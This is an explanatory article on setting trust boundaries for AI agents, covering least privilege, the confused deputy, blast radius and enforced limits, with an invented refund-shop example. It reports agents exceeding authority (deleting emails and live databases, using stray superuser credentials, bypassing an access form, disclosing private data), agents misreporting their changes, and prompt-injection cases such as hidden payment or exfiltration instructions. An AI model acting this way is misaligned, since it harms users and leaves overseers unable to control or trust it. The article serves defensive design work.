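# Trust boundaries for AI agents: the worst action an agent is authorised to take and who detects it first

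## What an agent is allowed to do, and where trust has to be checked

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running code, sending messages or calling other systems. Organisations use agents to process invoices, answer customers and maintain software. This work requires access to real accounts and records, and the same access lets an agent do serious harm without breaking into anything. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to work out how much it can do without someone else's approval, and how the people responsible will learn that something has gone wrong. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from computer security, where engineers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for shared computers.

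### From a sentence to an effect

An agent works in rounds, unlike a chatbot, which answers a question. In each round it takes a step, checks the result and revises its plan. It stops when the job is finished or when it has to ask somebody a question. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip.

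Her sentence goes first to the harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, its tools and the place where its actions run. The harness passes the sentence to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model plans to transcribe each photo, pick out the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense and submit it through the company's system. For each step the model proposes an action and the harness runs the matching tool, in this case the company's expense software. Without that tool the model could read a receipt but not file it. When the tool contacts the expense system, it presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of who is calling. The system checks the credential and records the claim, and the money arrives in the employee's bank account some days later.

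In Anthropic's version, the hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap and the expense system flags it. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, a step nobody had listed in advance, and continues once she agrees.

Sources use the word "harness" differently. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) use it for the whole layer of software around the model, which is the wider sense given above. OpenAI also warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from anything. What the agent can reach depends on the computer it runs on, the credentials it can use and the controls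 around both.

### Identity, access and granted authority

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. The employee signs in, and the expense system recognises the credential that the agent's software presents, but neither check determines what the agent may do for her.

Access is what the agent's tools and credentials make technically possible. Suppose the IT department gave the agent a token belonging to the finance team. The agent can now submit claims, but it can also approve them, read every colleague's claims, and change the bank account into which the company pays reimbursements.

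An agent's granted authority is what the responsible people have permitted it to do, and this may be much narrower than what its credentials allow. The employee asked the agent to submit the receipts from one trip, and the company allows that within its expense rules. The agent is not permitted to approve the claim, although the finance token would allow it to.

Older texts do not always separate access from authority. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding text of the field, defines authorising someone as granting them access. That definition works when an administrator writes the permissions into the machine, but an agent receives much of its permission in ordinary language, and the machine may enforce something quite different. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research,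 therefore defines a grant as the part of a user's authority that she delegates to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. It defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. An agent may be able to call a tool without being authorised to use it.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take actions that they have the access, but not the authority, to take. In its opening example, a woman asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives several threads and deletes a few messages while making the list. They were promotions, and she lost nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions. The researchers used 44 documented cases of overstepping to build 286 tasks in a test environment that deliberately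 left the forbidden action possible. Across 6,864 runs, with four models and three harnesses, agents took an action outside their permission 19.2% of the time. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion is no evidence that the agent stayed within its permission. These figures don't estimate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers modelled the tasks on cases where agents had overstepped and put pressure on the agent to do so again. They do show that current agents sometimes exceed their authority when their access allows it.

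### Trust boundaries

If access and authority can differ, something has to check requests wherever the difference could do harm. Security engineers find those points by threat modelling, a methodical review of how a design could fail or be abused. They draw a diagram of the system's programs, its data stores and the flows between them, then mark trust boundaries with dotted lines. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describing Microsoft's method, defines a trust boundary as the border between trusted and untrusted elements and calls it perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. The article notes that trust depends on the matter at hand, since people trust a dentist with their teeth but would not ask the same dentist to change their spark plugs.

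According to Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls that cross a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted, validate it, or block it. Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the earlier article, later offered a stricter reading in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He wrote that a boundary exists only where some control separates different parties, so a dotted line on a diagram protects nothing unless a check enforces it.

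The receipts request crosses several trust boundaries. Photos and hotel invoices come in from outside the company. If the agent sends the photos to an outside transcription service, another company holds them. The agent submits the claim to the expense system, which sends a payment order to a bank. Zhou and Zhang argue that each crossing needs its own decision, because valid permission at one boundary doesn't authorise anything at the next. For example, an employee who lets the agent read the expense policy has not allowed it to email the policy to the hotel.

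### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for how much access an agent should have is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. Under this rule, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

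The same paper gives an airline example. A reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings for people whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. The airline might withhold the list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Applied to the expense agent, the rule would replace the finance team's token with one that can submit claims for only one employee and expires when the job is done.

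Deployers often give agents more access than they need. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber security agencies, mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Excess access becomes more dangerous when a program acts for several people. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive debugging output. To let the compiler record usage statistics, the company's engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records.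 A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers added the licence. Nobody had stolen a password. The compiler had authority from both its customer and its owner, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the customer could have passed on only a permission the customer already held.

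An agent with the finance team's token is in the same position as the compiler. A colleague who has no right to see other people's claims can ask the agent what everyone spent on hotels last month. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes this condition as one in which the user lacks permission for a resource, but the agent has that permission and uses it on the user's behalf. Its example is an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent for all salaries.

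### What agents change

Least privilege depends on someone knowing in advance what the job requires. Developers of a conventional program fix its sequence of operations when they write the code, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang observe that two routes to the same goal can require different permissions. To avoid blocking useful work, an administrator has to grant enough permissions for every possible route, which is far more than any single route needs.

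OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent might handle the same invoices when a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to a superior. The conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal would help get the invoices processed and try to pay for it. Even if the vendor and amount are within its limits, nobody has authorised it to sign a contract. The agent also works at software speed, which leaves little time for anyone to step in.

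Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a similar episode from testing in *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, 2026). His team had built an agent that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, although no one had told it to.

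An attacker can also steer an agent by hiding instructions in material it has to process, which is called prompt injection. One of the hotel invoices could contain a line directing that reimbursements go to a different bank account, and a vulnerable model might comply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a harder form of Hardy's problem, because the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, the program that decides whether to act on it is probabilistic, and the chain of authority runs through people, agents and services that each see only part of it. In the paper's worked case, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent but omits the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because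 it cannot detect that the order began in a stranger's email.

Agents can overstep even when no one is attacking them. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. A defence that only looks for hostile text would miss the failures under ordinary pressures, which were more frequent.

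### Rawat's question

After an AI agent deleted the live database of the car-rental software company PocketOS, Kamal Rawat responded with *An AI Agent Wiped a Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), an article on the developer site DEV. Rawat proposed that anyone reviewing an agent's design ask what happens if the agent "makes the worst decision it's technically authorized to make", and who finds out first.

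The word "technically" refers to access, so the answer has to come from the agent's credentials and tools rather than its job description. If the expense agent has the finance team's token, its worst decision might be to redirect everyone's reimbursements to one account and approve the claims. Colleagues whose money never arrives find out first. If the token can only submit one employee's claims, the worst decision is a false claim, which the manager who has to approve it can catch before the company pays. The first half of the question is therefore about the agent's worst completable action, meaning the most harmful outcome it can bring about before an independent check.

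If the user is the first to detect an agent's worst authorised action, Rawat writes, the designers have only hoped for a trust boundary. These users learn of the failure from the damage, after the action has taken effect. They usually cannot revoke the agent's credentials or stop its other work. Some harms never become visible to them, and a colleague whose claims the agent has disclosed may never hear of it. Rawat describes a support system, without naming its owner, that filed a serious security incident as a feature request. The security team heard about it from a customer 72 hours later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent misusing a valid credential leaves log entries that look legitimate, so logs may not reveal the failure sooner. A user who reviews a proposed action before it takes effect is in a different position, because the designers have made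 that user part of the check.

Engineers and researchers disagree about what the main protection should be. Some favour enforced limits, arguing that an agent cannot misuse access it does not have. Others want a person to approve each consequential action, because they think only someone who understands the purpose of the work can judge whether a step belongs to it. A third group would let agents act while automated monitors examine what they do, arguing that people cannot keep up with the volume of approval requests and soon stop reading them. A fourth group expects every safeguard to fail at some point, so its priority is being able to undo whatever an agent does.

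## How to work out the worst action an agent can complete

Whatever kind of protection a deployer prefers, they first have to know the worst the agent could do. OpenAI's enterprise guide of August 2026 offers three measures. The reachable surface covers everything the agent can read or connect to, every action open to it and every place to which it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst action the agent can complete.

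OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they are sent. Its reachable surface is broad, because it can open sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. The approval step prevents it from emailing a record to a stranger on its own. But the agent has already read the record, and the contents could leave by another permitted path. If the agent can also search the web, it could put a customer's name and medical complaint into a search query without anyone's approval. That disclosure would be its maximum completed effect.

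The blast radius also includes harm that a reviewer approves by mistake. A hurried reviewer might send a message without noticing that it contains a paragraph from another customer's case. Removing web search would make the worst action the agent can complete less harmful, but that risk would remain.

Other sources use "blast radius" differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to whatever one mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision, which is close to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates it as scope times severity. Scope is whether the agent could reach one file or the whole organisation, and severity is whether the result would be an annoyance or a true incident. OpenAI's two terms have the advantage of separating harm that nobody decided on from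 harm that somebody allowed.

### List everything the agent can reach

The first step is to list the agent's tools, its credentials and everything its runtime can read. The runtime is the software environment where the agent's actions run, whether on a laptop, on a server or in a container.

Deployers easily overlook what the runtime can read. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how this happened at PocketOS. An agent working in staging, a test copy of the live system, hit a credential mismatch. It found a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups on that volume. A list of the tools the agent was supposed to use would not have included that token.

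The same researchers, who develop a database tool, tested for this behaviour by giving small open-weight models database tasks under restricted accounts and leaving a superuser's credential in an application table. Agents read and used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. Most agents never came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. These models are far weaker than the ones companies usually deploy, so the rates may not carry over. The results are still reason enough to list every credential the agent can read, whether or not anyone expects it to look for them.

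*Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls such credentials ambient because the agent, its subprocesses and any code running beside it can read them, and because they work from anywhere. It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

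An agent's access can extend beyond its own credentials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also counts network routes, tokens delegated by others and services that will act on the agent's behalf. If the agent can call a service that issues credentials, the inventory of its access should include everything those credentials would give access to.

### Write down what each operation can do

The next step is to write the effect of each operation beside its entry. A single connection to a ticket system may let the agent search tickets, change records, write to customers and administer accounts. The same command-line program can issue a harmless read or a destructive request.

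The entry should give the largest effect the receiving system will accept. For example, administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents for companies can restrict an action's parameters. "Can issue refunds" might then become "can issue refunds of up to $200 each", provided the system refuses larger amounts.

General descriptions of permissions can mislead. Kaya and colleagues built restricted accounts by following database vendors' advice on least privilege. The accounts could not drop a table, but on nearly every database they could still delete all its rows, which destroys the data just as thoroughly. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the restrictions barely changed the loss of original rows. They mainly stopped agents from dropping a backup copy.

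An operation's effect also depends on how the deployer has set up the system. Agents with unrestricted accounts on the database Valkey caused lasting loss in 57 trials. In 23 of them, the agent ran a command meant to clear the staging data and emptied the live data instead. The researchers had put the live data in the database where every connection starts, so the command emptied it if the agent forgot to switch databases first. A team that described this command as "clears staging" would have recorded its purpose but not the fact that it could also empty the live data.

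Reading belongs on the list too. It changes nothing in the system, but no one can undo a disclosure.

### Combine permitted steps into chains

Operations that are acceptable separately can do harm together. OpenAI points out that an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside can disclose that data. An agent with unrestricted internet access and a shell, which lets it run commands on a computer, can bypass higher-level controls.

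A team can find such chains by drawing a graph in which each system or data store is a point and each permitted operation is an arrow. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agents' trust and authorisation, describes methods that define the scope of an impact as every resource a program can reach in such a graph. The team can find possible disclosures by tracing the arrows from each sensitive source to each outside destination. To find what an attacker might achieve by prompt injection, it can start from each place where outsiders can insert text and look for operations that are hard to reverse.

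TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by the testing company Vals AI in which six AI assistants tried to recover the price of a cancelled train journey after the claims deadline had passed. One of them, Fable 5.1, found information about the passenger's sick mother in a confidential email and shared it with five organisations, including the bank. To do this, it needed only permission to read the mailbox and send messages.

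A chain can also be one operation repeated. In the same simulation, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Any one of those emails would have been unremarkable. Vals AI ran each model once, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs.

A chain of actions can include steps taken by other agents. Clinton's team at Anthropic assessed an agent that helps staff respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the company's Slack chat and draft documents. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 the team replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human arrived. It then used Slack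 to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix.

A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the limits held. Clinton says the worst case is now an uploaded code change that contains a production log line. The team had originally listed the agent's permission to post in Slack, but had not foreseen that the agent would use it to recruit another agent. Clinton concludes that deployers should limit access and actions without relying on what they believe today's model can't do. A team listing chains should include those that the permissions allow, even if the current model seems unlikely to attempt them.

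Some chains also remove the evidence. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A team should look for any chain that ends by deleting the records that would have revealed it.

The number of possible chains of tool calls grows quickly with the number of tools, and people disagree about whether a list of them can ever be complete. Even a partial list will usually include worse outcomes than those found by reviewing each tool alone.

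### Strike out only what an independent check stops

The team can now remove from the list any effect that the agent can't complete on its own. This applies only if a person or system outside the agent's control must allow the effect, and the agent can't make or change that decision.

Instructions to an agent don't limit the worst action it can complete. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, blast radius depends on what the agent can actually do, and a warning in the prompt doesn't change that. Kaya and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an application's live database during a declared code freeze. OpenAI similarly distinguishes an enforced policy, which can block a payment above a threshold, from an advisory check, such as a second model that recommends escalation. It advises against relying on advisory checks alone for effects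 that must never occur automatically.

An effective control may still block only one route to an action. Clinton recommends removing the delete action from an agent's tools if the deployer fears losing a production database. He also warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could delete the database that way. Deletion therefore stays on the list of actions the agent can complete until the team closes the other routes or the database itself rejects the agent's request.

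The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check permissions only when the agent starts and then keep relying on that decision. A check at start-up can't stop an action that becomes inappropriate later.

A backup may reduce the harm, but it doesn't stop the action, so the team should record the backup under reversibility. The backup may also be lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a database loss in which the capability that deleted the live data was enough to delete the backup too.

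Before ruling out a forbidden action, the team should attempt it in a test environment with the agent's real permissions. OpenAI recommends testing normal use and realistic failures at the point where the control is supposed to act.

### Rank the remaining effects

A team can rate severity using the four-level scale in MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to agents. In that version, a catastrophic failure compromises the whole process, and a critical one produces materially incorrect results or misses significant findings. A marginal failure leaves results degraded but usable, and a negligible one has minimal impact on operations.

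Reversibility needs its own entry because a minor harm can be permanent and can affect someone who never dealt with the agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not put that customer back.

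Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends partly on settings that nobody chose with agents in mind. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents with unrestricted accounts caused permanent loss of protected rows in 15% of trials on SQLite but in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table.

If two effects are otherwise similar, the one that is harder to detect is worse. People notice if an agent deletes the orders table, because the shop stops working, but if the agent alters the amounts in some of the orders, the shop carries on with wrong figures.

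### Write down who would notice and who can stop it

For each of the worst effects, the team records who would notice it, by what signal and how soon, and who could then stop the agent. The signal should not depend on the agent's report. In at least 20% of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change.

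The incident agent at Anthropic was better monitored. Every action went into the company's central security monitoring system, so Clinton expected anything unusual to surface in minutes. For comparison, he cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider.

The relevant time period ends when the harm stops, which may be well after the first alert. Someone has to read the alert, understand it and have the power to act, and stopping an agent may leave its credentials usable. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that every such question needs a named owner. "The security team" is a poor answer if nobody on that team is on duty at night or can disable the agent's payment token.

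### An illustration: the refund agent

The following company and its figures are invented. An online shop uses an agent to settle complaints about late or damaged orders. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, issues a refund and closes the case. The order system shows the agent only the order in the open case, and the email tool can write only to that customer, so the agent can disclose little to anyone else.

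The payment service accepts refunds of up to $200 each and at most 20 a minute. It rejects larger amounts, which go to a supervisor. It doesn't check whether the goods were damaged or whether the customer has already had a refund. The agent's instructions forbid duplicate refunds, but nothing enforces that rule.

Repeated actions can cause a larger loss than any single action. The payment service refuses a $5,000 refund, but the agent can pay $200 again and again. It might misread an error message as a failed payment and retry, or follow an instruction that a customer has hidden in a complaint. At full speed it pays out $4,000 a minute, with every payment within its limit. A team that looked only at single actions would record the worst loss as $200.

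The most the shop can lose is the smaller of two amounts:

maximum loss = min (cumulative cap, limit per action × rate × time to detect and stop)

A cumulative cap limits the total amount refunded. Once the total reaches the cap, the payment service refuses every further refund until a person intervenes. Without a cap, only the second amount applies.

| What ends the payments | Time at full speed | Refunds paid | Maximum loss |
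|---|---|---|---|
| The finance team notices and stops the agent after a day | 24 hours | 28,800 | $5,760,000 |
| An alert leads someone to stop the agent after an hour | 1 hour | 1,200 | $240,000 |
| The payment service enforces a cumulative cap of $10,000 | 2.5 minutes | 50 | $10,000 |

The worst action the agent can complete is therefore to issue permitted refunds repeatedly, and the loss depends on how long this continues. Going from daily to hourly detection reduces the maximum loss by a factor of 24. Lowering the limit per refund to about $8.33 would achieve the same reduction, but it would make the agent useless for most complaints. The time it takes to stop the agent after detection adds to the loss at the same rate. If an engineer needs fifteen minutes to find the right switch, the shop can lose another $60,000.

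The customers are unlikely to report the problem, since they are receiving money. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issued a refund against company policy, after which the customer left a glowing review. The agent then began to grant refunds more freely. The story illustrates the problem, but it is weak evidence that this happened, because Amla, an executive at the consultancy Kyndryl Consult, names neither the company nor a source.

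The cap works differently from detection, because it limits the loss even if nobody is watching. It has to sit in the payment service, and the service has to count each refund before paying it. Otherwise several simultaneous requests could all pass the check before the total changes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this condition part of a formal definition. Each resource *r* gets a score between 0 and 1 for the harm it could contribute, and an agent has a ceiling on the total. The agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources within its permissions for which

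blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling − budget already consumed

If the ceiling is 0.5 and the agent has used 0.3, it can still use a resource scored 0.1 but not one scored 0.25. The system updates the amount used in one indivisible step before each action runs. If an agent hands work to another agent under this scheme, the second agent's blast radius never exceeds the first one's. In the refund shop, by contrast, ten copies of the agent, each with its own $10,000 cap, could lose $100,000 in total.

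The shop also has to choose how often the cap resets. If it resets every midnight and nobody notices the false refunds for thirty days, the loss can reach $300,000, so the worst case again depends on detection time. A cap that never resets would eventually block honest refunds. Even a daily cap may block them after a week with many delivery problems, so somebody has to be available to examine the payments and raise the cap.

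The formula suits harms that build up, such as payments, messages or deleted records. It is of little use for disclosures, where one action may release a whole database in a second. Faster detection may limit the harm that follows, but only restricting what the agent can read or send reduces the first loss.

### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in aerospace, car manufacturing and medical devices use a related method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each component, they list the ways it could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and measures against it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an extension that also ranks the failures by how critical they are.

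The ranking often uses three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection measures how hard it would be to catch in time. The engineers multiply the three to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first.

A team assessing an agent can use much of FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI with a table that links each failure to its causes, observable signals and controls. The causes include organisational ones, such as unclear escalation paths, that a list of tools and credentials would leave out.

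Multiplying the scores, however, can rank a catastrophic outcome below a moderate one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of an AI system that learned in training to trick its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Those ratings might score 10 × 1 × 10, or 100. A moderate fault that happens often and is fairly easy to catch might score 5 × 6 × 4, or 120, and so rank higher.

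The scores also lack a fixed unit. A failure with a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 4, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. In the refund example, an engineer might score detection after an hour as 4 and detection after a day as 7. Moving from an hour to a day would then raise the risk priority number by 75%, but the maximum loss would rise 24-fold. Different people may score the same failure differently. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to reduce this subjectivity with software, and finds that language models also estimate the scores inconsistently and need human validation.

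Averages can hide severe failures. Boston and colleagues argue that an agent with a mean accuracy of 87% may be reliable on routine tasks but fail unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk. To keep severity visible, they require human review of every finding in the top two severity levels.

Looking only for the worst action an agent can complete ignores likelihood, so a team could spend limited resources on outcomes that will never occur. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify agents' actions by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility. But an estimate of likelihood can go out of date without any visible change to the system. This happened with Anthropic's incident agent, when a new model began to use an old permission in a new way. A sensible compromise is to consider likelihood when choosing which problems to fix first,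 but keep the unlikely ones on the list.

FMEA is also limited for agents because it covers components one at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider this insufficient where risks arise from interactions between models, people and tools. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts start from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and work out how the system's control over its parts could allow them. Tracing chains of permitted operations is simpler and has some of the same benefit.

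### A one-page record

The results should fit on one page that the person on duty can read during an incident. The left-hand column below can be used for any agent. The right-hand column shows how the invented shop might fill it in after introducing the cap.

| Entry | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent, purpose and accountable owner | Settles complaints about late or damaged orders; head of customer service |
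| Tools, credentials and anything else the runtime can read | Order lookup, refunds, email, case closure; one payment token; search of the runtime found no other credentials |
| Text from outsiders that can influence it | Customers' messages |
| Worst completable action, and the chain that leads to it | A complaint leads to repeated refunds of $200 without a valid claim |
| Enforced limits | $200 per refund, 20 refunds a minute, $10,000 a day across all copies of the agent |
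| Maximum loss | $10,000 a day until someone notices |
| Can the company reverse it? | Partly; it would have to recover the money from customers |
| Who notices, by what signal, how soon | Payments engineer on duty, from an alert when the cap blocks a refund, after 2.5 minutes at full speed; finance team for smaller losses, from the next morning's accounts |
| Who can stop it, how, and how long it takes | The same engineer, by halting the agent and disabling its token; 15 minutes in the last drill |
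| Effects struck out, and the test that justified it | Refunds above $200; the payment service refused one in testing |
| When to repeat the analysis | New model, tool, credential or limit |

The article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests a way to check the answers. The team picks one production agent and one consequential action from the previous week, then tries to work out from existing records alone who the agent was, what it could do, why the system allowed the action and what had influenced it. For the shop, the action could be a $200 refund. If the records don't show which complaint led to it, the finance team will have trouble telling a false refund from an honest one the next morning, and the estimated detection time is too short.

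## The case for limits the agent cannot change

The cap in the refund shop works because the payment service enforces it and the agent cannot raise it. Security engineers who favour enforced limits want every important restriction to work like this. They regard a prompt as a request, which the agent may fail to follow. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that expecting an agent to follow a policy is different from having a control that stops it. He adds that a model can't give itself permission by concluding that a step would help complete the task.

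Safeguards that run inside the agent have the same weakness as the prompt, because text that subverts the agent can subvert them too. *Agent Authenticator* examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, and for that reason lists such safeguards among the causes. The shop's payment service compares an amount with a limit. It never reads the customer's complaint, so no wording in the complaint can change the result.

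Enforced limits also make it easier to work out the worst action an agent can complete, because a team can derive it from the settings of a few systems without predicting what a model will do. The limits on Anthropic's incident agent, for example, still held after the model changed.

### One access request, limit by limit

In the same article for Biometric Update, Vivek Vuppala, whose test agent tried to change permissions directly, follows one request through a safer design. Emily, an invented employee, has a customer review the next day and asks the company's assistant to get her view access to the usage dashboard for Acme, the customer. The company knows who she is from her sign-in and what she wants from her request, but it still has to decide what the agent may do about it.

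The first limit is a separate identity for the agent. OpenAI recommends a non-human identity, linked to the person who started the task but distinct from that person's account. The company can then deny the agent actions that Emily may take herself, and can revoke the agent's access without revoking hers. Where the systems support it, the running program proves its identity to a trusted service, so it needs no stored password or key. Letting the agent use a shared administrator account is quicker, but the application then can't distinguish the agent from an administrator, and its log won't record that Emily wanted the change or whether anyone approved it.

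The workflow then authorises the agent for this one task. It takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session and finds the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she is allowed to find. A policy check confirms that she works on Acme's account and may ask for viewing access. The agent shows her the exact request. Once she confirms it, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the agent retries, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

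OpenAI describes a similar step in which the task becomes a token, tied to the running agent and the person who started it. The harness exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each intended for one resource and action. Two existing standards provide the mechanisms for this within OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent can act for Emily under its own identity, using a token that names them both. With Rich Authorization Requests, it can ask for one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, where an older system might have granted access to all of them. As Vuppala points out, neither standard defines what Emily may delegate. Her organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

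In a company with a policy gateway, the agent's calls pass through this program before they reach the systems the agent uses. The gateway compares each call with a set of rules and refuses anything they don't expressly allow. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a prototype in which a user asks an agent for this month's sales report. The prototype records that request, with a time limit, in a form the agent can't alter. The gateway lets the agent read the report but blocks any attempt to delete it, even though the user has permission to delete files, because the user asked only to see it. Reading another team's private report might look like part of the task, but a second check applies company policy and blocks it.

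Oracle uses two independent checks so that an error in one doesn't necessarily cause a larger problem. A likely place for an error is the step that turns a sentence into a fixed request. If "show me the sales report" becomes "read any report", only the policy check is left to catch the mistake. Vuppala's design reduces that risk by having Emily confirm the exact request. Refusing by default also matters because a list of forbidden actions covers only those its writers thought of. Kaya and colleagues tested such a list placed in front of databases, published the bypasses they knew of, and concluded that it could supplement least privilege but not replace it.

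While her request is pending, Emily tells the agent that the dashboard's owner is out and asks it to give her access. The agent tries to change the permission itself, but the application identifies the caller as the agent and refuses. In Vuppala's design, the agent's connection can only check access, and a separate provisioning service holds the credential that can change it. When the designated approver agrees, that service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record and ignores anything the agent has written. It also checks that Emily still works on Acme's account. The application can check every attempt to change its permissions, including calls that bypass a gateway. OpenAI therefore advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

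The last limit is on the network. Suppose the dashboard's description in the catalogue contains a hidden instruction to send Emily's customer list to an outside address. The agent is allowed to read the catalogue, so access rules alone won't stop the attack. If the agent's runtime can connect only to approved destinations, the transfer fails. This limit won't prevent a leak through an approved destination, as with the search query in OpenAI's customer-case example.

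Vuppala suggests testing the design by rerunning Emily's request with the same sign-in and urgency, and letting the agent try to grant access directly. The application should refuse, and her permissions should not change.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

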